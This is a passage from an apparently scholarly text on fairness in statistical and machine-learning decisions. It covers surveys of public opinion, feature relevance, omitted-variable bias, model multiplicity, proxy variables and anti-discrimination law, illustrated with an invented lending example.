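Kiviat removed some of this ambiguity in a February 2019 survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,095 American adults. She asked about 16 kinds of data that a car insurer might use and 16 that a lender might use, and told respondents that the company's statistical analysis had found each kind helpful in predicting claims or missed payments. About three-quarters still thought it unfair for car insurers to use grocery purchases, and nearly as many objected to lenders using race.

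Opinion depended heavily on what the feature was used for. Three-quarters of respondents thought it fair for a car insurer to use speeding tickets, but only 33% thought so for a lender. Credit scores showed the reverse pattern, with 68% accepting them in lending and 36% in car insurance. These answers fit the argument about unrelated parts of life better than the argument about choice. People choose their groceries and the websites they visit, but respondents ranked both near the bottom, along with race and sex.

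Respondents split almost evenly on whether it was fair for lenders to use the number of addresses a person had lived at in five years, with 36% calling it fair and 37% unfair. In their written explanations, those in favour often took frequent moves as a sign of instability. Those against pointed out that people also move for a better job or to be near family, and that the data don't distinguish them from people who were evicted. Kiviat found the same complaint about insurers that track when people drive. "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer," one respondent wrote. Most of these critics accepted that companies sort people into groups, but objected to groups that put people who had done something wrong together with people who hadn't.

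The two studies suggest different remedies for disagreement. Grgić-Hlača and Gummadi's team concluded that people reason alike about fairness but disagree about the facts, especially about what causes what, so better data might help them agree. Kiviat's respondents remained divided even though they all received the same fact about prediction. Facts about causes might reduce disagreement more, but no dataset can determine whether someone who moves for work deserves to be grouped with someone who moves to escape a debt.

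A majority opinion in a survey cannot show that a feature fails to predict, or that using it is wrong. Many people once thought it fair to pay married men more because they had families to support. Respondents may also change their minds when they learn who would pay more if insurers stopped using a feature. Kiviat did not tell her respondents this, and careful drivers with good credit scores might be among those paying more. Companies can still use surveys to learn which features their customers will resent, and the results can give lawmakers a reason to look at features that are not on any list of protected characteristics. A majority can bind insurers only by legislating, as California's voters did with Proposition 103.

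## Statistical relevance and why it depends on the other features

Kiviat told her respondents that every kind of data on her list had helped a company predict claims or missed payments. That statement is incomplete, because a feature can help a company that knows little about its customers but be useless to one that knows more. Postcode is one such feature in the invented lending example.

### Strong and weak relevance

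John, Kohavi and Pfleger (1994), in *Irrelevant Features and the Subset Selection Problem*, compared earlier definitions of relevance and found that all of them gave odd results for a simple example. In the example, two features, X1 and X2, are each 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally common. The outcome Y follows an "exclusive or" rule, meaning that it occurs when exactly one of the two features is 1.

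| X1 | X2 | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Y is 1 half the time whether X1 is 0 or 1, so knowing only X1 doesn't help predict Y. The same is true of X2. A developer who tested the features one at a time would discard both, even though together they determine Y exactly.

The full puzzle has three more features. X4 is always the opposite of X2, so it carries the same information. X3 is a coin flip unrelated to Y, and X5 is its opposite. One earlier definition counted a feature as relevant only if it changed the probability of Y by itself, which makes all five irrelevant. Another made all five relevant, including the coin flip.

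John and colleagues proposed two degrees of relevance instead. Let S stand for all the features other than X.

- X is strongly relevant if P(Y | X, S) differs from P(Y | S) for some combination of values that can occur. It then holds information that the other features together do not supply.
- X is weakly relevant if it is not strongly relevant, but P(Y | X, S′) differs from P(Y | S′) for some S′, a selection from S that may be empty. It helps only when certain other features are missing.
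- X is irrelevant if neither condition holds.

In the puzzle, X1 is strongly relevant. X2 and X4 are weakly relevant, because a developer needs one of them but not both. X3 and X5 are irrelevant.

A Markov blanket is a set of features that makes all the others redundant for predicting Y. M is a Markov blanket if P(Y | M, all other features) = P(Y | M). The complete list of features always meets this condition, so the interesting case is a Markov boundary, a blanket that would stop being one if any feature were removed. The puzzle has two Markov boundaries, X1 with X2 and X1 with X4. If the law forbade using X2 but allowed using X4, there would still be no statistical reason to prefer either boundary.

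Nilsson, Peña and colleagues (2007) proved in *Consistent Feature Selection for Pattern Recognition in Polynomial Time* that such ties disappear if every combination of feature values can occur. The smallest blanket is then unique and consists of exactly the strongly relevant features. They argue that most real data meet this condition because measurements contain noise. But a developer with a limited number of records may still be unable to tell which of two nearly identical features is redundant.

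Limited records can also make a useless feature look sufficient. John and colleagues give the example of a program that searches hospital records for the smallest set of features that determines the diagnosis. It would choose the patient's social security number, which matches every past patient to a diagnosis but does not help diagnose new patients.

### What happens when the law removes a feature

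Postcode is only weakly relevant. It adds nothing once the lender knows group membership, because 20% of group members and 10% of others default wherever they live. But a lender that knew nothing else about an applicant would raise its forecast of default from 15% to 18% on learning that the applicant lives in postcode 1. Group membership is strongly relevant and forms the smallest Markov blanket by itself.

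If a law then forbids the lender to use group membership, postcode is the only feature left. Removing it would take the lender back to a forecast of 15% for everyone, so postcode has gone from redundant to strongly relevant. The law caused this change by shortening the list of features, while people's addresses and their likelihood of default stayed the same.

The lender can reverse the change by asking about another feature. Suppose that savings explain the difference between the groups, so that 5% of applicants with savings default and 25% of those without, whatever their group or postcode. In both postcodes, a quarter of group members have savings, compared with three-quarters of the others. The default rates are then 20% for group members and 10% for others, as before. Once the lender asks about savings, it no longer needs postcode, which had been indispensable, or group membership. Both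 are now only weakly relevant. The lender refuses the 500 applicants without savings, and 25 of the 500 it accepts default, compared with 50 defaults when it uses group membership and 60 when it uses postcode. It still refuses 75% of group members and 25% of others.

### How a feature absorbs the effect of a missing one

Many scoring models are linear, which means that they multiply each feature by a number, its coefficient, and add up the results. In such a model, simple algebra shows what happens to the remaining features when a developer leaves one out. Let x be the feature that the developer keeps and s the one that is missing, and suppose that the outcome y really follows

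y = b₀ + b₁x + βs + e,

where e is random noise. The best linear guess of s from x is

s = a₀ + δx + u,

where δ = Cov(x, s) / Var(x) measures how strongly s goes with x, and u is the part of s that x does not predict. Putting the second equation into the first gives

y = (b₀ + βa₀) + (b₁ + βδ)x + (βu + e).

Since neither u nor e is correlated with x, a developer who fits the model without s will get the coefficient b₁ + βδ for x. This is x's own effect (b₁) plus the effect of the missing feature (β) times its association with x (δ). Statisticians call the extra term βδ omitted-variable bias. Collecting more records does not reduce it.

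For the lender, postcode has no effect of its own, so b₁ is 0. Group membership raises the risk by 10 percentage points. The share of group members is 80% in postcode 1 and 20% in postcode 0, so δ is 0.6. The coefficient of postcode is therefore 0 + 10 × 0.6 = 6 points, which is the gap between the forecasts of 18% and 12%. All 6 points come from the difference in group membership between the postcodes. Postcode would fail a test like the European Commission's for insurers, which requires true risk factors, but the lender could not find this out without data on group membership.

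Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, gives an invented example in which employers pay 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and deduct 500 for immigrants, who have less education on average. If a developer leaves out ethnicity, the model recommends 602 plus 128 for each year of education. Žliobaitė concludes that removing a sensitive feature is likely to amplify discrimination, but compared with what the employers actually pay, this model narrows the gap. In the ten records behind the example, natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, and the model reduces this to 333. However, at 100 a year, the difference in education accounts for only 260. The remaining 73 is part of the old penalty for being an immigrant, which the model now applies through education.

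Žliobaitė's remedy is to fit the model with the sensitive feature and then replace that feature's contribution with the same constant for everyone. The lender would find a coefficient of zero for postcode and forecast 15% for every applicant. This removes the bias, but the lender can no longer tell applicants apart. The lender must also collect the information it is legally supposed to ignore, and Žliobaitė reports that lawyers were strictly in favour of removing the feature anyway.

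The effect also occurs in real data. *A debiasing technique for place-based algorithmic patrol management* (2024) describes crime-prediction models for four cities, from which researchers removed features that contributed a lot to the predictions and correlated strongly with race. The poverty rate was among the features they removed most often. When they removed a feature, the contribution of related features often rose sharply, which pushed those features over the researchers' limit too. The models' accuracy did not change significantly, which suggests much of the removed information was redundant.

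*Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) describes how a missing feature can affect models that score written applications. If women do more public service than men, and public service matters for the job but the model's features do not capture it, other features that differ between men and women will take its place. Changing only the signs of gender in an application could then change its score, even if the past decisions the model learned from were unbiased. Omitted variables can also distort statistical tests for discrimination, and *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact* (Jung, 2018) warns that controlling for irrelevant factors can do the same.

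### Relevance to the outcome and relevance to a model

Strong and weak relevance are defined for a population, without reference to any model. Nilsson and colleagues define relevance separately for a trained classifier, a model that outputs a decision. A feature is relevant to the classifier if replacing a person's value for that feature with a randomly drawn one would sometimes change the decision.

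A feature can be strongly relevant in the population without passing this test. In Nilsson and colleagues' example, the probability of an outcome rises steadily from 0 to 50% as a feature goes from 0 to 1. The best classifier always predicts that the outcome will not occur, so the feature never changes its prediction. Likewise, a lender that refused only people more likely than not to default would accept everyone in both postcodes, so no decision would rely on postcode even though it predicts default.

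A model can also rely on a feature that is irrelevant in the population. John and colleagues built a dataset in which four features determined the outcome, a fifth matched the outcome 75% of the time, and a sixth was random. A standard program that sorts cases by one feature after another started with the fifth feature and then used the random one. When John and colleagues used a search procedure to drop features that did not help, the error rate fell from 18.8% to zero.

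### Equally accurate models that use different features

Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022) use the term *Model Multiplicity*, also their paper's title, for the common situation in which several models predict an outcome equally well but differ in how they work or whom they favour. They cite two credit models that make identical predictions, where the explanation for one model's decisions refers to gender and the explanation for the other's refers to income and tax payments. An applicant could thus be refused by both models, for an unlawful reason by one and a lawful reason by the other. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cautions that different feature attributions are not conclusive evidence that two models work differently. Feature attributions, such as Shapley values, divide a model's output among its features.

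Different models can fit the same data equally well, which weakens a common way of investigating secret models. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS risk scores, found that race helped predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race or on proxies for it. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) argues that another model might have reproduced the scores just as well without race, by giving more weight to age or criminal history.

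Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, propose measuring how much a feature matters across all the good models of a chosen type. A model counts as good if its error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. These models form the Rashomon set, named after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter. For each model, they shuffle the feature's values among people, so that everyone has somebody else's postcode, for instance. Model reliance is the model's error after shuffling divided by its error before. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference, and 2 means that it doubles the error. Model class reliance is the range from the lowest to the highest model reliance in the set.

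Fisher and colleagues applied this method to 3,373 black and white defendants from Broward County, with a margin of 10%. Their target was the COMPAS score for violent reoffending, not whether the defendants reoffended.

| Features shuffled | Reliance of the reference model | Range across the good models |
|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 |
| Age, number of prior offences, felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 |

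At least one good model ignores race and sex, but every good model relies on the other three features. Fisher and colleagues infer that race and sex play at most a modest role in COMPAS, and possibly none. This inference assumes that at least one model of their chosen type relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them or on proxies missing from the data. It also treats prior offences as an acceptable feature. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that minor past convictions can act as a proxy for race, because police arrest some groups disproportionately. A model could therefore have no reliance on race (a score of 1.00) and still get much of the same information from a defendant's record.

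Another difficulty in the lending example is that someone has to choose both the margin and the measure of error. In the table below, error is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with default counted as 1 and repayment as 0. One unit of profit is the profit from one repaid loan, and a default loses about 5.7 units, in line with the lender's limit of 15%.

| Feature used | Error | Model reliance | Applicants refused | Profit |
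|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.1175 | 1.17 | 500 without savings | 333 |
| Group membership | 0.1250 | 1.04 | 500 group members | 167 |
| Postcode | 0.1266 | 1.01 | 500 in postcode 1 | 100 |
| None (15% for everyone) | 0.1275 | n/a | Nobody | 0 |

With a 10% margin, all four models count as equally good, although one earns nothing. Shuffling postcodes raises the postcode model's error by only about 1%, yet every refusal depends on postcode. Most of the error arises because nobody can tell which individuals will default, and no feature in the table helps much with that. A model reliance close to 1 is therefore weak evidence that a feature has little effect on who gets a loan. Black and colleagues apply a stricter standard, under which equally accurate models are functionally indistinguishable, and note that what counts as indistinguishable depends on the context.

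Recent studies have found multiplicity at several stages of development. Ewald, Binder and colleagues (2026), in *CASHomon Sets*, found that a feature's importance can vary substantially from one type of model to another, and they question the common practice of interpreting data through a single type. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) reports that even equally accurate models of the same type pick out different genes, and that the range of training settings researchers try determines which genes they report. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) recommends looking for conflicting predictions by training many models while varying both the data sample and the settings, because varying only one of them misses some conflicts.

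When a model refuses someone whom an equally accurate model would have accepted, it raises a question of fairness. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) likens the developer's choice between such models to a coin flip, and considers this more serious in law or medicine than in hiring, where an applicant can try another employer. Pauline Kim argues that nobody is entitled to have a developer choose one equally accurate model over another. If she is right, a developer looking for less discriminatory alternatives is free to pick the model with the smallest disparity between groups. But a developer could also pick a model for worse reasons and defend the choice by citing its accuracy.

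### Choices that come before the calculation

Developers have to make several choices, starting with the target, before they can calculate how relevant any feature is. Age and prior offences are highly relevant to the COMPAS score, but this does not show how relevant they are to violence. Even a model of reoffending usually uses arrests or convictions as its target, because nobody has a full record of crimes.

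Developers also choose whose records to use. A lender knows only whether the people it lent to repaid, so a feature's relevance among past borrowers may differ from its relevance among all applicants. The choice of features then determines which ones are redundant, just as including the question about savings determined whether postcode was redundant.

The way a developer encodes a feature can also affect whether it counts as relevant. John and colleagues note that programmers often turn a category into a set of yes-or-no columns, any one of which can be worked out from the rest. If a lender records sex in two columns, one for "male" and one for "female", neither column is strongly relevant, because each makes the other redundant. An auditor who removed one column at a time would find that the predictions stayed just as good, and might wrongly conclude that sex did not matter.

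## Proxy variables

Most substitutes for a protected characteristic are less exact than a second column recording sex. A postcode, for example, is only a rough indication of group membership. Such substitutes are usually called "proxies", but lawyers and computer scientists define the term in several ways, so a feature can be a proxy under one definition and not under another.

### Capacity and use

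In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) compared earlier definitions and treated two elements as basic. Proxy capacity is how accurately someone could infer the protected characteristic from the feature. Proxy use is how much the feature causally affects the model's output.

Someone guessing whether an applicant to the invented lender belongs to the protected group would be right half the time without the postcode and 80% of the time with it. This improvement measures the postcode's capacity as a proxy, which would be the same even if the lender never looked at addresses. The postcode's use depends on the lender's model. If the lender changes only an applicant's postcode, from 0 to 1, its forecast rises from 12% to 18% and the approval becomes a refusal.

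In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) propose a legal test for the EU. They point out that a program could probably predict skin colour from photographs of faces, but that not every facial recognition system uses this capacity to disadvantage anyone. Under their test, a claimant has to show both that a system has such a capacity and that it uses it to disadvantage people.

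Whether a model counts as using a feature depends on whether other features are allowed to change with it. A model for hiring software engineers might give a lot of weight to years of programming experience and almost none to degree subject. Changing only the degree subject would then hardly affect an applicant's score. But people who study software engineering start programming earlier, so a different degree would also have changed their experience. Niki Kilbertus and colleagues, whose causal definitions Weerts and Tschantz both discuss, let experience change along with the degree. By their measure, the model could well be using degree subject.

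A proxy can also consist of several features. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year. Once enough women have graduated, attendance alone reveals little about a person's sex, but attendance combined with being over a certain age reveals it completely. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius imagine a company finding that 90% of people with a certain car model, postcode and range of birth years have dark skin. The company could then use this combination to hide deliberate discrimination.

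### Three definitions

The rival definitions are easiest to compare as causal graphs, in which an arrow from one variable to another represents an assumption that the first causes the second. Let A be the protected characteristic, P the feature, Y the outcome the model predicts, and U some other cause.

- **Any correlated feature.** P is a proxy if it goes together with A for whatever reason. The graph could be A → P, or A ← U → P.
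- **Causal descendant.** P is a proxy only if A causes it, directly or through other variables: A → P. This is Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, and they add that people must choose which descendants to label as proxies.
- **Stand-in for the characteristic.** P is a proxy if it helps predict Y because it carries information about A: P ← A → Y. Other variables may lie between A and Y.

The third definition comes from Prince and Schwarcz (2020), in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*. They test for it statistically by adding the characteristic to the model and seeing whether the feature still predicts the outcome. Their example is a life insurer whose model sets higher prices for members of a Facebook group that campaigns to improve African Americans' access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of some cancers. Many members probably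 have these cancers in the family. Adding genetic data to the model would probably stop group membership from predicting claims, so membership is a proxy for genes. It is not a proxy for race, because it would predict claims just as well if race were added, even though the higher prices fall mostly on Black customers. Prince and Schwarcz assume here that factors such as income and access to healthcare explain any racial gap in life expectancy.

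Weerts and colleagues consider a case in which education makes people less religious and also affects their vocabulary. A hiring model that judges application letters by vocabulary could then put religious applicants at a disadvantage. Yet vocabulary would not count as a proxy for religion under either of the last two definitions, because religion does not affect vocabulary, and vocabulary predicts qualifications because of education.

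| Feature and characteristic | Correlated | Causal descendant | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode and group membership | Yes | Only if membership affects where people live | Yes |
| Facebook group and genes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Facebook group and race | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vocabulary and religion | Yes | No | No |

California's employment regulations on automated decision systems, in force since October 2025, adopt the first definition, under which a proxy is a characteristic or category that closely correlates with a protected one. They do not specify how close the correlation must be. They also do not ban proxies outright, since an employer breaks the rules only if its selection criteria discriminate.

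Correlation is an easy criterion to check for proxies, but it is too broad. Tschantz gives the example of a genetic test for sickle cell anaemia, whose results correlate with race. It would be odd to call the test a proxy for race when it detects the cause of the disease. A correlation could also be strong across the United States, absent in Georgia and strong again in Atlanta, so somebody has to decide which population to use.

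The causal definition can miss deliberate proxies. Tschantz describes an employer who wants to avoid staff with high healthcare costs and so prefers applicants willing to gather shopping carts. Good health leads to both low costs and this willingness, but neither causes the other. The definition also requires a lender to know why group membership and address are correlated, which it seldom does. The 1,000 applicants in the running example would look the same whether landlords had steered group members into postcode 1 or some earlier event explained both membership and address.

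Prince and Schwarcz's definition matches the complaint that a company is doing indirectly what the law forbids it to do directly. But whether a feature counts as a proxy under this definition can change when the lender collects more data. In the version of the example where savings explain default, postcode stands in for group membership, which stands in for savings. Prince and Schwarcz call this indirect proxy discrimination, and it disappears once the model includes savings. More data doesn't remove proxy discrimination when the characteristic itself causes the outcome, as the gene for Huntington's disease does. Sex in car insurance falls in between, because it predicts claims partly through how carefully people drive, which insurers have only recently begun to measure with devices in the car.

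The statistical check can also fail when two features are almost identical. Some methods split the weight evenly between them, so either one appears to be a proxy for the other. Tschantz concludes that no single definition is right, and that a rule against every feature with some capacity and some use would forbid almost all classification.

### "Inextricably linked" in European law

In the EU, the strength of a proxy can determine which kind of discrimination a claimant can allege. Using a criterion that is "inextricably linked" to a protected characteristic is direct discrimination. Direct discrimination generally cannot be justified, so a lender could not defend itself by proving that the criterion predicts default, just as insurers could not rely on accurate actuarial tables in *Test-Achats*. A looser proxy usually leads to a claim of indirect discrimination, which the lender can contest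 by arguing that its practice is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

The classic example is *Dekker* (1990), in which the EU's Court of Justice held that refusing to hire a woman because she was pregnant was direct sex discrimination, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. In the same year, the UK's highest court decided *James v Eastleigh Borough Council*. The council let people swim free once they reached the state pension age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men, so a man of 61 had to pay and a woman of 61 did not. British judges have since read this case as requiring exact correspondence, meaning that everyone the criterion disadvantages must have the protected characteristic, although the criterion need not disadvantage everyone who has it.

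Postcode fails this requirement in the running example, because 100 of the 500 people the lender refuses are outside the group. The combination of car, postcode and birth years would fail too, since 10% of the people it picks out do not have dark skin. The combination of age and a school that used to admit only boys would pass.

The Court of Justice has been less strict and less consistent. In *WABE* (2021), it held that an employer's ban on all visible political, philosophical and religious signs was not direct discrimination, but that a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be. Wearing a large sign does not correspond exactly to religion, since some people wear large political signs, but some religions require a head covering. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra proof of identity. The Court found no inextricable link between country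 of birth and ethnic origin, because nobody can presume that each country has only one ethnic group.

A company may still be liable for discrimination when a proxy is only weakly linked to a protected trait. In *CHEZ* (2015), a Bulgarian electricity supplier had placed its meters about six metres up in a mostly Roma district and at a normal height elsewhere. The EU Court of Justice said this could be direct discrimination if the supplier had done it for reasons related to ethnic origin. It also allowed a shopkeeper who was not Roma to bring the complaint. By that reasoning, if a lender chose postcodes to avoid a group, people outside the group who lived in those postcodes and were refused loans might also have a claim.

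Weerts and colleagues think most of these rulings fit a "but for" question. A pregnant woman would not be pregnant but for her sex, and a man of 61 would have swum for free but for his sex. They infer that courts require a deterministic link, not just a probable one, though no court has said so. An applicant from postcode 1 would struggle to meet this standard, since a fifth of people outside the group live there too.

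A claimant must also prove that the decision used the proxy, and it can be misleading to ask whether the outcome would have been different "but for" a protected characteristic. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. She argued that she would not have been dismissed if she had been a man. She lost because the tribunal found that the reason for the dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship and that her sex was only part of the background. According to Weerts and colleagues, the best reading of the cases is that the proxy must have had a significant influence on the decision.

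American law puts more weight on intent. In the mid-20th century, many banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods, a practice known as redlining. Prince and Schwarcz treat this as disparate treatment, because the firms chose the areas to avoid Black customers. A lender whose software learns the same pattern without the lender intending it would normally face only a disparate-impact claim. Under the CFPB's 2026 rule, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not authorise such claims.

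### How much capacity is too much

American lenders have long had to screen their models for proxies without an official threshold. Institutions often keep green, yellow and red lists of variables, according to interviews for Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), and one interviewee complained that regulators had given no concrete guidance. Sharma proposed a test that gives a numerical answer in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026).

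The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as single postcodes or bands of income, and flags the feature if the share of group members in any one region reaches a threshold T. Checking regions separately matters because an average over all values can hide a revealing one. Weerts and colleagues measured how much a person's role in the household reveals about their sex in a well-known set of US census records. The overall score was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, but 19,715 of the 19,716 people recorded as "husband" were men.

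The threshold depends on a Bayes factor, B, which is how many times more common a region is among group members than among everyone else. If π is the group's share of all applicants,

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ).

In the running example, 80% of group members and 20% of others live in postcode 1, so the Bayes factor is 80 / 20 = 4. Half of all applicants belong to the group, so π is 0.5. If the lender asks for a Bayes factor of at least 3, the threshold is

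T = 1.5 / (0.5 + 1.5) = 75%.

Group members make up 80% of postcode 1, so the test flags postcode. If the lender asks for 19, the threshold is 9.5 / 10 = 95%, so postcode passes.

Sharma fixes B instead of T because a fixed share would treat small groups differently. A threshold of 95% requires a Bayes factor of 19 for a group that makes up half of the applicants, but about 614 for a group that makes up 3%. With B set at 3, the threshold for the smaller group is about 8.5%. Fixing B requires equally strong evidence for every group, but it also lets the test flag a region where more than 90% of people are outside the group.

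The test excludes the outcome so that a feature's status does not change from one prediction task to the next, so it can't distinguish a stand-in from a real cause. In the case where savings explain default, group members make up 75% of the applicants without savings. A threshold of 3 would therefore flag savings as well as postcode.

The practitioner chooses the threshold B, and Sharma uses 3 and 19 as example values. Sharma suggests taking reference points from features that the industry already accepts, such as credit scores, whose distributions differ between demographic groups. A lender could then set B just high enough to allow the features it wants to use. Sharma works for the lending platform Upstart, which funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. The law article *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* suggests instead that lawmakers develop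 caps on "proxy power" over time.

Lenders rarely know their applicants' race, so they usually estimate it, often from surname and address. Sharma shows how to lower the threshold to allow for errors in these estimates. But the correction fails when the feature being tested is also used to make the estimate, as postcode would be.

### Why deletion is not enough

A test of one feature at a time also misses features that reveal little separately but a lot together. Suppose the lender adds a second feature that is just as informative as postcode and unrelated to it within each group. An applicant who has the telling value of both is 4 × 4 = 16 times as likely to be a group member as not, since the two groups are the same size. That is a probability of 16/17, or 94%. With three such features it is 64/65, or 98%. The lender's forecast for these applicants rises with each feature:

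| Features with the telling value | Probability of group membership | Forecast of default |
|---|---|---|
| None known | 50% | 15% |
| One | 80% | 18% |
| Two | 94% | 19.4% |
| Three | 98% | 19.8% |

A lender that knew the applicant was a group member would forecast 20%. A lender that used three ordinary features instead would forecast almost the same figure, and a threshold of 5 would have allowed each of those features.

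Gillis (2022), in *The Input Fallacy*, took mortgage applications collected by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, removed one characteristic at a time and tried to predict it from the remaining data. Gillis measured the predictions by their AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random person with the characteristic above a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The AUC was 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status. Most of the remaining variables were traditional ones for mortgage lending, so Gillis expects that lenders with data on people's online behaviour could predict such characteristics better.

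Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that a lender can make an algorithm non-discriminatory by controlling its inputs. Deleting a characteristic from the inputs fails to hide it and can even widen the gap between groups. Gillis wants regulators to examine the algorithm's prices instead. The two AUC figures show that an algorithm can infer the characteristics, but not whether a lender's algorithm uses them in pricing. The slides for *Fairness in Algorithmic Credit Pricing* (2023) describe a hypothetical lender that Gillis built to study pricing, which learned from 2,000 past borrowers and set prices for 2,000 new ones. The defaults were simulated, so the exercise can't establish how much a real lender's forecasts depend on age or marriage.

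Crystal Yang and Will Dobbie studied bail decisions in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* (2020), using records from New York City's pretrial system. They report that nearly all commonly used algorithms include features that correlate with race, and that the resulting proxy effects put Black defendants at a disadvantage.

Prince and Schwarcz think that deleting a forbidden characteristic from the inputs is bound to fail when it predicts the outcome and no permitted feature captures the same information more directly. If a law bars an insurer from seeing genetic test results, the insurer's software can still infer some of the same information from people's spending, movements or television habits, and more data makes the inference more accurate. Language models have the same problem because they can infer a writer's group from dialect.

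### Fitting with the characteristic and averaging it out

Another approach is to include the characteristic when fitting the model, then predict as if everyone had its average value. Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed this in *Implementing Anti-Discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011), and Žliobaitė's remedy is essentially the same.

In the running example, group membership adds 10 points to a base risk of 10%, and postcode adds nothing. Half of the applicants belong to the group, so the forecast for every applicant is

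10% + 10 × 0.5 = 15%.

Savings would keep their full effect, because group membership adds nothing once the lender knows about them.

The remedy does not always change who gets a loan. Suppose living in postcode 1 itself raises the risk by 2 points, perhaps because a local factory has closed, and the average risk is still 15%. A model without group membership would give postcode 8 points, 6 of them from omitted-variable bias, and would forecast 19% for postcode 1 and 11% for the other. Pope and Sydnor's method leaves only the 2 points and forecasts 16% and 14%. The lender's limit is 15%, so it refuses everyone in postcode 1 under either model. Prince and Schwarcz would count postcode as a proxy in the first model, because part of its usefulness comes from group membership. Postcode is not a proxy under a stricter definition that Sharma traces to the Federal Reserve, which requires its whole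 link with default to run through group membership.

The remedy uses the protected characteristic, which a strict reading of the law might forbid. Sharma's second proposal, to alter a flagged feature instead of deleting it, has the same problem because the alteration also has to be trained on group membership. Sharma concedes that it is not settled whether the law allows this.

Defenders can reply that the finished model never receives an applicant's group, so two applicants who differ only in group get the same forecast. This is also true after deletion, but group membership then still affects the forecast through postcode and accounts for the whole gap between 18% and 12%. If the law is meant to stop group membership from affecting loans, the remedy serves that purpose better than deletion. Yang and Dobbie tested a version of the remedy on the New York data and found that it would detain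 substantially fewer Black defendants than the usual algorithms.

The reply is weaker against people who object to companies holding such data at all. It also does not remove the cost. In the original example, a lender that forecasts 15% for everyone accepts every applicant and makes no profit.

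## Disparate impact and the test of business necessity

American law does not automatically condemn the invented lender for relying on postcode, even though it refuses 80% of the protected group and 20% of everyone else. Where a statute allows disparate-impact claims, the lender can try to justify the feature, and the applicants can try to show that it didn't need it. Disparate impact is really a procedure for arguing about relevance. Under Title VII, the employment statute, it has three steps:

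1. The claimant proves that a particular practice causes a disparity between protected groups.
2. The employer proves that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by proving that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another practice that serves the same need with a smaller disparity.

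The party that has to prove a point loses on it when the evidence is evenly balanced. Courts and Congress have therefore disputed who bears the burden of proof almost as much as what "necessity" means.

### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

The disparate impact doctrine comes from the Supreme Court's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company* (1971). Duke Power had kept its better jobs for white employees. It later required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for those jobs. White applicants did far better on these requirements, which the justices attributed to segregated schools. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the justices ruled for the black employees because the company had never studied whether either requirement was related to job performance. A vice president testified that the company had judged that the requirements would improve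 the workforce. Employees who had no diploma and had never taken the test were performing satisfactorily. Chief Justice Burger wrote that an employer may test how well someone suits a particular job, but not "the person in the abstract".

The diploma requirement failed in *Griggs* because nobody had shown that it predicted job performance. The justices did not have to decide whether an employer may use a feature that does predict performance but still shuts out a group.

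As Spiropoulos recounts in *Defining the Business Necessity Defense to the Disparate Impact Cause of Action*, courts at first placed a heavy burden on employers and later relaxed it. The Supreme Court relaxed it further in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries where most cannery workers were nonwhite and most other workers were white. The Court held that the workers could not rely on that contrast alone and had to identify the specific practice that caused it. It also held that the employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason, which the workers then had to disprove. Congress reversed this second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which wrote the three steps into Title VII but did not define business necessity.

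The Supreme Court extended the doctrine to housing, by five votes to four, in *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). A Dallas non-profit complained that Texas gave too many tax credits for low-income housing in mostly black areas and too few in white suburbs. About 92% of the subsidised units in the city were in census tracts where white people were a minority. The trial judge required the state to prove that there was no less discriminatory way to allocate the credits, and ruled for the non-profit because the state could not do so. During the state's appeal, the federal housing department issued a regulation that instead required the claimant to prove that there was a less discriminatory way, and the appeal court sent the case back.

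The justices allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act but limited them. A statistical disparity is not enough by itself, claimants must meet a "robust causality requirement", and defendants must have leeway to explain the interests their policies serve. The non-profit ultimately lost in *Inclusive Communities Project v. Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs* (2016), where the trial judge in the Northern District of Texas found that it had not proved even its initial disparate-impact case.

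The causality requirement could matter to the invented lender. Its postcode rule determines its refusals, so in one sense the rule plainly causes the disparity. But the lender could answer that the disparity comes from housing patterns it had no part in creating. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that this kind of analysis leaves out the history of segregation. If a court accepted the lender's answer, almost no proxy could support a claim, since nearly all proxies depend on patterns that predate the model.

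### Measuring the disparity

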